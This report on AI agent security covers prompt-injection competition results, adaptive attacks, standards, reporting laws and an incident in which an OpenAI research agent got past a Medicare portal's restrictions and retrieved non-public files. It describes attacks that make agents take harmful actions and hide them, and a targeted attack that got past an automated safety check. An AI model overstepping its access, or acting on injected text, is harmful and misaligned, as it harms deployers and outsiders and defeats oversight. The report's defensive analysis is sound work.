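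Each of the 41 scenarios put an agent partway through an ordinary task, such as summarising emails or fixing code. Participants had to make the agent take a specified harmful action by writing one piece of text it would read next, such as a product review or a comment in a file. In most scenarios, the agent's final reply also had to hide what it had done. Software checked the action and an AI model graded the reply. Participants did not know which model they were attacking, so a provider's reputation could not influence their choice of target.

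Of all the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or about 3.2%. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that every model fell at least once. The rates varied widely:

| Model | Developer | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 8.5% |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 1.0% |
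| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 0.5% |

The other eight models were between these extremes, with OpenAI's GPT-5 models towards the safer end. Capability explained little of the difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. The developer's training methods seem to matter more. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time against agents that call business tools, as the procurement agent does, compared with 3.1% against agents that operate a screen and 2.5% against coding agents.

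Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is to a single message. Their participants could read the whole conversation and knew which action to aim for, whereas a criminal emailing a company would have to guess both. The organisers also had providers turn off their filters, and most models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that may help them resist attacks.

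In another respect the rates are too low, because they average over everyone's attempts, including beginners' failures and the trials that skilled participants made before succeeding. When Gray Swan used only "very strong" attacks in a separate test, 4.7% of single attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. That is about nine times its competition rate. Participants in the competition also found at least one successful attack on Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. The competition rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating one firm's chance of being hijacked.

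Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the developer Reflection. A new contest rewards injection attacks on agents as companies sell them. It should give a better idea of what a deployer faces because it tests the surrounding software along with the model.

### Newer models and attackers who adapt

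The best results have since improved. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from the system card for Opus 5, the safety report that Anthropic published with the model in July. On Gray Swan's benchmark of indirect attacks, attackers who targeted Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. The 15-attempt success rate was 16.5% against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic chose to publish this comparison. Gray Swan also gives model providers attack data from its competitions to train on, so the benchmark may overstate the resistance of models whose developers make good use of the data.

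On 7 October, OpenAI published *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), its system card for two newer models. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but 97.13% of indirect ones. About one in 35 indirect attacks succeeded. The test differs from Gray Swan's, so the figure does not show whether GPT-6 Sol is safer than Opus 5.

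A fixed test can also make a defence look better than it is. Developers often ran AgentDojo, an influential benchmark from 2024, and other tests of its generation with attacks already in circulation. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each defence. Dziemian and colleagues point out that these attacks got past defences whose reported attack success rates had been 0%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a contest in which people attacked ten models and five defences on AgentDojo's tasks.

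Evaluations in 2026 found similar gaps. OpenAI used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in a copy of the Gray Swan competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, none of which it had trained on, while human attackers had succeeded in only a small share. It then practised on a simulation of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. When it attacked the real machine, it achieved all three of its goals, including cutting a price to 50 cents and cancelling another customer's order.

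Safeguards around the model can fail in the same way. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's automated check in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios, each run ten times. A researcher's targeted attack then worked in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of trials. It made the dangerous route look like the normal way to finish the job, without giving the agent a harmful order, which leaves a filter little to detect.

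Cisco tested 15 models and found that the one that looks safest can change when an attacker keeps trying over a conversation. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4's failure rate rose from the low single digits on one message to nearly 25% over a conversation. Claude models reached 11 to 16%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which had done relatively badly on single messages, had the lowest rate over a conversation, at about 8%. The attackers wrote to the models directly, so these rates do not carry over to hidden text in an email.

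### What repeated attempts add up to

An attacker who can send one email to the procurement agent can usually send 200. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%

Independence means that the failure of one attempt tells you nothing about the next. Real attempts are not like that, and measured rates climb more slowly than the formula predicts:

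| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The most likely reason is that an average combines easy targets with hard ones. Suppose that each attempt has a 10% chance of working in 5% of situations and no chance in the rest. The average is still 0.5% per attempt. After 200 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable 5% of situations and failed in the others, so the overall chance of being hijacked is about 5%. If every situation were equally vulnerable, the same average would give a 63% chance. Providers could help by publishing rates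 for each scenario as well as the average.

However, an attacker who sees how the agent responded can improve the next attempt, so the chance of success rises as the attack goes on. In the competition, where participants had this feedback, successes against each model kept arriving at a roughly constant rate. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports no sign of a plateau. An attacker can also reuse a successful attack. When the organisers repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again.

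A deployer can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how many messages the agent reads from any one sender, and by investigating failed attempts instead of discarding them. Neither measure helps much against an attacker who has already perfected the message on a private copy of the same product.

The damage from a successful attack depends on what the agent is able to do. At the 63% chance of at least one success, a procurement agent that can pay out $5 million has an expected loss of about $3.2 million, assuming a successful attacker takes all of it. If the provider makes the model ten times more resistant, the chance over 200 independent attempts falls to 9.5% and the expected loss to about $476,000. If the deployer instead caps payments at $50,000, the expected loss is about $32,000. The cap reduces the expected loss more than the tenfold improvement does, and the deployer can set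 it without waiting for the provider. With both, the expected loss is under $5,000.

A payment cap does not protect medical records or trade secrets, and one successful hijacking of an agent that reads them may expose everything it can open. A plan-first design helps if the work is predictable enough. Otherwise the deployer has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the system can't tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model, according to David C, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

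## Which protection standards exist, and what do they require?

A deployer that has to choose its own precautions can draw on a growing number of standards, guides and laws. The usefulness of each depends on whether it is binding, whether it was written for agents, whether outsiders can test a firm's compliance, and whether it covers harm beyond the firm. No document does well on all four criteria. Most of the guidance written for agents is voluntary. The European Union's binding law was not written for agents, and it imposes its main security duties only on certain uses. The most detailed American standards are unfinished.

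### The Five Eyes guidance

The broadest official advice is the guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published on 1 May 2026. The agencies sort the risks of agents into five categories:

- **Privilege:** an agent has more access than it needs, or someone steals its identity.
- **Design and configuration:** the deployer sets the system up badly, for example by checking permissions only when the agent starts.
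- **Behaviour:** the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, deceives people or falls for an attacker's manipulation.
- **Structure:** the links between agents and tools allow one fault to set off others.
- **Accountability:** nobody can work out why the agents acted as they did, or who is responsible.

The structural and accountability categories matter most where several agents work together. In the agencies' hypothetical structural failure, a small flaw in the coordinating software makes a group of agents replan and hand tasks back and forth until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then make up results, which others accept as true. One agent picks a malicious tool, which sends back instructions that compromise a neighbouring agent. In the accountability example, several agents each handle part of the approval for a payment that turns out to be wrong, and the logs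 are too fragmented for the firm to tell which agent caused the error.

The agencies group their recommendations by stage, from design to daily operation. Besides the registers, short-lived credentials, approvals and protected logs described earlier, they want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default. They also recommend that deployers allow only approved versions of approved tools, prevent agents from changing their own privileges, and be able to restore an earlier working version. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree, and for high stakes they add a human approver. Agreement among agents may add little protection if they all run on the same model, since one injected text could fool them all.

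The guidance is voluntary, and only parts of it can be tested. An auditor can check whether an agent has permission to alter its logs, or whether a system rejects an unregistered key. It is much harder to check whether a firm's input validation is "robust", because the agencies set no pass mark. They also concede that weaknesses in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

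To address harm beyond the firm, the agencies ask organisations to share information about threats and vet outside components. They describe failures cascading only within one organisation's system, but do not examine what would happen if hundreds of firms ran the same faulty agent.

Their most restrictive advice is to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest that a firm consider whether it needs a repetitive process at all, since dropping it may be safer than giving it to an agent. Taken literally, the limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rules out the procurement agent, which reads confidential contracts and pays suppliers. A firm that followed it might let an agent match invoices to orders but leave payments to staff.

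Some deployers already use agents for more than the low-risk work the agencies advise. The agencies note that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. The narrow, supervised uses that Reid and colleagues found in Australia fit the advice fairly well, but coding agents that can reach live databases do not. The agencies also set out controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if every deployer kept to low-risk work. The advice is probably best read as a starting point for firms new to agents, with the remaining controls for firms that go beyond it.

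US government officials disagree about human approval, one of the main controls in the guidance. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports on a public discussion in October. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at Customs and Border Protection, said a human must always be in the loop. Rudolf Rojas, a security lead at the Department of Agriculture, doubted that agencies with shrinking resources could keep a person involved at every step. He preferred to restrict agents' privileges and monitor the agents continuously.

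### NIST's unfinished work

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes some of the most widely used computer security standards. In January 2026 its AI centre, CAISI, asked industry and researchers for evidence on securing agents. *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems* included a question about possible gaps in existing cyber security approaches.

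CAISI launched a wider programme the following month. According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents and other systems work together, and research into agent identity and security testing. It is due to produce voluntary guidelines, but the initiative itself is a programme of work, so a firm cannot comply with it.

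NIST has made the most progress on identity, meaning how a system determines which agent is making a request and on whose authority. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft plan that consisted largely of questions. They asked how to set least privilege for an agent when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do, how an agent could prove its authority for a particular action, and how to trace that authority back to a person.

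Booth and colleagues planned to build on standards that firms already use. One is OAuth, which lets a program act with a limited token instead of a user's password. Another is SPIFFE, which gives each running piece of software its own cryptographic identity. They restricted the first phase to agents inside a business, excluding those from untrusted outside sources. That phase would therefore cover the procurement agent's access to the finance system, but not a supplier's agent that contacts the procurement agent.

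In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* argued that early agent deployments were repeating old mistakes, including shared passwords, permanent keys and agents that run under an employee's own account. The post also warns against relying on constant requests for approval. Attackers already exploit people's habit of approving repeated requests by sending them login prompts until they accept one.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026) set out ten principles on 27 October. The plan had by then drawn more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* (2026). Under the principles, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. Software separate from the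 agent's own decision-making should determine what the agent is allowed to do. The agent's actions should be recorded in a log it cannot alter.

NIST acknowledges that today's standards and products do not fully meet every principle. It plans to run laboratory demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with worked examples, detailed enough for readers to build them. Until the guide appears, a buyer can use the principles to question a vendor but has no agreed way to test the answers.

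A second NIST project could eventually provide more precise requirements. US federal agencies must select security controls from the SP 800-53 catalogue. A *control overlay* adapts that catalogue to a particular use by specifying which controls apply and how. Assessors already check systems against these controls, so an overlay for agents would give them specific requirements to check agents against.

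NIST proposed AI overlays in August 2025. Two of the five proposed uses concern agents, one for a single agent and one for several working together. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposals and gave no publication date for their overlays. The only overlay outline it offered, from January, was for predictive AI, which makes forecasts or classifications.

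A third project adapts NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general guide to managing security risks, for AI. ABA Banking Journal's *NIST releases draft guidelines for AI cybersecurity* (2025) reports that NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The preliminary draft covers agents along with other kinds of AI. According to Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, it adds priorities to the framework rather than replacing it.

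All this guidance is voluntary for private firms, but it can still gain legal or commercial force. Mondaq's article suggests that regulators and plaintiffs could use the AI profile to judge whether a firm took reasonable care. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) expects that NIST's agent standards may influence procurement requirements and the supervision of financial institutions. A bank could, for example, make a NIST guide binding on its suppliers by requiring it in their contracts.

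An executive order of 29 September 2026 told US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so NIST's recent documents call ordinary AI agents "SI agents". One of these documents, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, NSA and CISA, is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents.

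### Lists of risks and general AI standards

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. It lists ten risks and suggested remedies. The risks include hijacked goals, misused tools, abused privileges and failures that cascade between agents. Developers can work through the list when designing or testing an agent. OWASP does not certify agents against it, and a team could consider all ten risks and still handle them badly.

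The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's work to firms analysing threats. But they warn that OWASP's earlier list, for language models, and a similar catalogue from the research organisation MITRE may miss attacks unique to agents. Their suggested reading includes OWASP's newer list for agents.

ISO/IEC 42001, which the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2023, covers how any organisation that develops or uses AI should manage it. A firm must assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct its shortcomings, but it can make most technical choices itself. Independent auditors can certify that a firm meets the standard.

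A certificate therefore shows that a firm has a process for managing AI risk, not that a particular agent resists hijacking. Two firms could run the same procurement agent, one with a $50,000 limit on monthly payments and the other with no limit, and both could be certified as long as each had assessed the risk and recorded its decision. The newer ISO/IEC 27090 deals more directly with security threats to AI systems, but it offers guidance and has no requirements for an auditor to certify against.

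The European standards institute ETSI gives more technical detail in EN 304 223, which sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. The standard is based on a voluntary British code of practice. Among other things, it requires that an AI system have only the permissions it needs on other systems. An assessor can check an agent's actual permissions against that requirement. However, ETSI wrote the standard for AI in general, and firms can choose whether to adopt it.

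### Singapore's framework and the EU's law

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for agents in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. It covers similar subjects to the Five Eyes guidance but is more permissive, because firms choose suitable uses and set limits on the agent's tools and autonomy, with no general instruction to keep to low-risk tasks.

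The EU AI Act is binding, and its penalties include large fines. It requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to be appropriately accurate, robust and cyber secure. They must resist attempts by unauthorised outsiders to exploit weaknesses to change their behaviour. Deployers must follow the supplier's instructions, keep the system's logs and assign competent people to oversee it.

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by purpose, such as hiring or credit scoring, and has no separate class for agents. Its high-risk class therefore differs from what this report calls a high-risk setting. The recruiter's model in David C's example, which scores job applications, would probably fall into the Act's high-risk class. The procurement agent and a coding agent like the one at PocketOS probably would not, even though the procurement agent could lose far more money than the recruiter's model. Laws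 on data protection and computer security may still apply to these agents.

The start dates are less settled than the duties themselves. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards firms need in order to show compliance were late. Under that proposal, the duties would start by December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and by August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A deployer should check which date now applies to its use before planning around either timetable.

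Since August 2025, the Act has also required providers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect those models and the infrastructure they run on, and to assess risks that could spread widely. These duties address one way a single fault could affect many firms, but they do not control what access each deployer gives its agents.

### Certification for agents

AIUC-1 is a private standard from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also offers insurance for agents. Unlike ISO/IEC 42001, it combines checks on a firm's procedures with technical tests of the agent. Testers try to make the agent follow injected instructions or misuse its tools, and they repeat the tests at least every three months while the certificate is valid. An independent auditor reviews the results.

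This makes AIUC-1 the most directly testable of the standards written for agents. But the company selling the agent usually holds the certificate, and a customer can undo the protection by connecting the product to more systems or giving it credentials with broader access. A buyer therefore needs to know which version and configuration the testers examined.

The documents compare as follows:

| Document | Status | Binding? | Written for agents? | Can outsiders test compliance? | Beyond one firm? |
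|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Issued May 2026 | No | Yes | In part | Sharing of threat information |
| NIST identity principles | Issued October 2026, practice guide to come | No | Yes | Not yet | Little |
| NIST agent overlays | Proposed, no draft listed in October 2026 | No for private firms | Yes | Probably, once finished | Too early to tell |
| OWASP Top 10 | Issued December 2025 | No | Yes | No formal test | Cascades between agents |
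| ISO/IEC 42001 | Issued 2023 | No | No | Yes, for management processes | Effects on society, in general terms |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Issued | No | No | In part | Suppliers |
| EU AI Act | In force, with staggered dates | Yes | No | Yes, for high-risk systems | Yes, for the most capable models |
| Singapore's framework | Issued January 2026 | No | Yes | No formal test | Little |
| AIUC-1 | Issued 2025 | Only by contract | Yes | Yes | Large-scale misuse |

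### Permission at each call

The documents share vocabulary but differ in what they require, for example on when to check an agent's permissions. Suppose the procurement agent logs in to the finance system with permission to pay a supplier. The firm then learns that the supplier's account may be fraudulent and removes it from the approved list before the agent tries to pay. A system that checks permission only at login will send the money, while one that checks at each call will block the payment.

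The Five Eyes agencies explicitly ask for this control. They say a central service should verify the agent's identity and authorisation for each request, and the agent should provide fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call. OWASP's list has a similar remedy for abused privileges, which the security company Aikido summarises as policy-enforced authorisation for every action.

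NIST is moving in the same direction but has not finalised a requirement. In February, Booth and colleagues asked whether an agent's permissions could change with its circumstances, for example when it gained a new tool. The October principles favour temporary, revocable access and a fixed rule for each access decision. Exact instructions for building such a system will have to wait for the practice guide or the agent overlays.

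ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a check at each tool call, because it leaves the choice of controls to the firm. ETSI's standard limits how much access a system gets, which is separate from how often anyone checks it. The EU AI Act requires resistance to unauthorised interference but does not prescribe this method. Singapore's framework emphasises limits set in advance. AIUC-1 requires safeguards against unauthorised tool calls and has outsiders test them, so a check at each call would be one way to pass.

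Even the strictest wording leaves a gap because, as one reader commented on NIST's *Back to the Future*, an agent can drift from what its user originally approved while each individual authorisation is valid. The procurement agent might have permission to read a rival supplier's contract and to email suppliers. Each call would pass its own check, but together they could leak the rival's prices.

To catch an agent sending one supplier's prices to another, the service has to know what the agent did earlier and what task it was given. NIST points to Transaction Tokens, a specification in development, which would carry details of the original authorisation along a chain of calls. If one agent passed work to another, the second would receive less authority than the first. That would help with delegation, but the deployer would still need to write a rule against sharing those prices.

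### Old frameworks or new controls?

The Five Eyes agencies want firms to handle agent security within the cyber security frameworks they already use. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware, software and networks, so many of the threats are familiar. NIST likewise describes many of the identity problems with agents as decades old. Another argument is that the staff who control a firm's accounts and keys already work within these frameworks, while a separate AI programme might have no power over either.

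The PocketOS case supports them, because a token with narrower permissions and a delay before deletion would probably have limited the damage, and neither measure is specific to AI.

AIUC-1's backers argue that buyers need technical tests made for agents because general frameworks were not designed for systems that can be manipulated into misusing their access. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion, since they sell into the market such tests would create. But the same concern appears in official sources. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that security tools for agents have gaps, the relevant standards are immature, and rules designed for people do not always work for agents.

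Another reader of NIST's post rightly objected on technical grounds that permissions determine what an agent can reach, but not what it does with that access. An audit of the firm's accounts and passwords would not reveal how often a hidden instruction makes the agent misuse its access, so someone has to test this by attacking the agent.

The cloud provider AWS takes a position between the two. It treats AI-specific controls as additions to basic security and recommends starting with fixed limits outside the model, which the agent's reasoning cannot change. AWS also has a commercial interest, since it sells the infrastructure that would enforce such limits, but its advice is consistent with the evidence on payment caps and narrow credentials.

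The two sides' recommendations overlap. The Five Eyes agencies also recommend injection filters and simulated attacks on agents, which they would fit into a firm's existing security programme. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether a buyer should ask for a separate certificate. A certificate could help because few buyers can run good attack tests themselves, but a pass may reflect the test more than the agent, as happened with the commissioned test of Claude Code's automated check.

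For the procurement agent, it makes sense to start with the older controls, because the deployer can build a payment cap and a per-request check into the finance system without waiting for a new standard. A certificate or test report then helps the deployer choose between products, if it states who attacked the agent, how many attempts they had and whether they could adapt their attacks.

### Do firms that follow a standard have fewer incidents?

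There is little evidence on whether following these standards reduces incidents. Neither the Five Eyes guidance nor NIST's publications on agents cite a study comparing incidents at firms that followed their advice and firms that did not. The closest evidence comes from Halamish and Tokarev, who judged after the event which individual controls would have prevented the cases they collected. They did not measure what happened at firms that had those controls.

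A good study would be hard to do now. The Five Eyes guidance is seven months old, and NIST's practice guide does not yet exist. Researchers would need to know which firms had put a standard into practice, and to count incidents the same way at all of them. They would also have to account for the fact that careful firms will probably adopt standards first. Those firms might have fewer incidents anyway, or might report more because they notice more of them.

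## Who must report an agent incident, to whom and how fast?

Few laws currently require anyone to report an incident just because an AI agent caused it. A business usually has to report one only if it also counts as something else, such as a data breach or a disruption to an essential service. The newer AI laws mostly place reporting duties on model developers, and those duties apply only to very serious harm. Researchers could compare incidents across firms more easily if every firm had to report them in the same way.

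### The duties in law

Four European laws on security and data apply to agents because they cover computer systems in general. The NIS2 directive covers sectors such as energy, health and cloud computing. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers financial firms, the Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers organisations that handle personal data. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) is meant to cover operators of essential services. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable models.

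| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider; a deployer must alert the provider and the authority | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Originally August 2026; December 2027 or August 2028 under the Commission's proposed delay |
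| EU AI Act, most capable models | Model provider | Serious incident involving the model | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Without undue delay | August 2025 |
| NIS2 | Firms in listed sectors | Incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage to others | National response team or regulator | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month later | October 2024, through national laws |
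| DORA | Financial firms | Major computer-related incident | Financial supervisor | 4 hours after the firm rates it as major, and within 24 hours of awareness; two later reports | January 2025 |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Product makers | Flaw that attackers are exploiting, or severe incident affecting the product's security | National response team and ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, then a final report | September 2026 |
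| GDPR | Organisation in charge of the data | Personal data breach, unless a risk to people is unlikely | Data protection authority; also the people affected if the risk is high | 72 hours | May 2018 |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | "Critical safety incident" | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | Similar to California's | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 2027 |
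| CIRCIA | Operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | CISA, the US cyber security agency | 72 hours; 24 for a ransom payment | When CISA's final rule takes effect |
| US state breach laws | Holders of personal data | Usually, someone obtains listed types of data without permission | People affected, often the state attorney general too | Varies, often 30 to 60 days | In force in every state |

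For the shortest deadlines, the firm can send a brief first notice and correct it later, so they are less demanding than they look. Most of them start when the firm becomes aware of the incident, so a firm that never notices an incident doesn't miss them.

California sets a high threshold for reporting. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or loss of control over the model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, which the law defines as a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. The only other incident that counts is a model deceiving its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises a catastrophic risk.

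The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report incidents but sets no fixed deadline. A voluntary code that OpenAI has signed does set deadlines, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Providers have five days to report a serious cyber security breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The reports go to regulators, not to the public.

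CIRCIA became law in 2022, but nobody has to report under it until CISA's rule is final and in effect. CISA proposed the rule in April 2024 and later moved its target for the final version to May 2026. Operators should check the rule's current status before relying on it.

One incident can trigger several reporting duties. If someone hijacked an agent at a European bank and used it to leak customer records, the bank might have to report to its financial supervisor within hours and to the data protection authority within 72 hours. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed creating a single portal for such reports and extending the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours.

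### Failures that no rule catches

Suppose the procurement agent works for a furniture maker. It misreads a batch of invoices and pays $400,000 to the wrong suppliers, some of whom refuse to return the money. The agent uses its own credential and stays within its permissions, and no personal data leaks.

The furniture maker probably has no duty to report this to anyone. Procurement is not a high-risk use under the EU AI Act, and furniture is not among the sectors that NIS2 lists. The GDPR does not apply to the error because no personal data was lost or exposed. The agent's vendor has nothing to report under the Cyber Resilience Act unless the product's security was at fault. The loss is far below California's threshold. CIRCIA covers only events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and this agent had authority.

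If the deployer were a bank, DORA might apply, because it covers unplanned events whether or not an attacker caused them. But the event must also compromise the security of the bank's systems, and it is debatable whether a payment error by an authorised agent does that.

The GDPR counts the accidental loss or destruction of personal data as a data breach. If an agent deleted a European firm's customer database, as one did at PocketOS, the firm might have to report it within 72 hours. Most American state laws would not require a report, because nobody obtained the data.

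Harm to outsiders can also go unreported if it is diffuse or minor. OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web points out that this was not clearly a serious security breach or a serious harm, so the European code did not obviously require a report.

These laws are reasonable for their original purposes, because a regulator would gain little from reports of every wrong payment and firms would spend money writing them. However, if the same faulty model update had caused wrong payments at 300 furniture makers, each loss could be below every threshold while the total was $120 million, and authorities might not hear of a single case.

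Contracts can cover part of this gap. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 wanted stronger terms on when vendors must tell customers about incidents. A deployer could demand that its vendor report any fault that affects another customer on the same version, even if no law requires it.

### The Medicare statistics portal

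A case in Australia shows how reporting can fail even when the developer volunteers the information. It involved a research agent that OpenAI was running in an internal evaluation. No business had deployed the agent, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The case also involved the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public website where the agency Services Australia publishes aggregate figures from the national health insurance scheme.

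Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament on 23 November. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. On 18 June 2026, early on 19 June in Australia, the agent failed to get non-public data from another health agency and turned to the Medicare portal. It got past the portal's restrictions and retrieved both public and non-public files.

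The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Cyprus Mail reported that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the site held only aggregate data and no individual claims or medical histories. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that the agent had also visited three other Australian government sites, which Marles described as entirely normal visits.

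Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI found it while reviewing old training and evaluation runs, a review it began after its models broke into systems at the AI platform Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the Medicare case by 12 August. OpenAI waited another 29 days to tell Services Australia, which it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*.

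OpenAI's notice arrived on 10 September, 84 days after the access, in a mailbox meant for security tips from the public. OpenAI described the matter as a "security vulnerability" and offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that staff checked the mailbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes.

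The email then moved slowly through government:

- **11 September:** Services Australia's security team found the email in its daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **14 September:** After a weekend, the team began testing whether the weakness was real. Its head gave other technology executives an initial warning.
- **15 September:** The team confirmed the weakness, and the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate.
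- **19 September:** The news had taken nine days to reach the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute.
- **22 September:** Services Australia contacted OpenAI for details for the first time, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach.

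The wording of the email may have contributed to the delay. Vulnerability reports usually describe a weakness that someone could exploit, and many turn out to be wrong. This one described access that had already happened, but Services Australia spent its first days checking for a weakness and took 12 days to accept the offer of a conversation. OpenAI had not written to the agency's security centre, which worked around the clock.

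Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said incident reports should be prompt, complete and sent to the right recipient. The Russian news site The Insider reports in *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI* that he told ABC OpenAI's reporting had not met these standards. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

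A legal deadline would have removed only part of the 84 days. If OpenAI had been required to report within 72 hours of 12 August, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, almost four weeks earlier than it did. Only better monitoring of the agent or the portal could have shortened the period of up to 55 days before OpenAI noticed. Albanese said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

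Evidence can also be lost when notice comes late. An executive at the security company Mitiga writes in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that organisations typically keep logs for 90 days. On that schedule, the portal's records of 19 June would have expired around 17 September, two days after Services Australia confirmed the weakness and five days before it contacted OpenAI. Other cases took longer. Google needed about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May.

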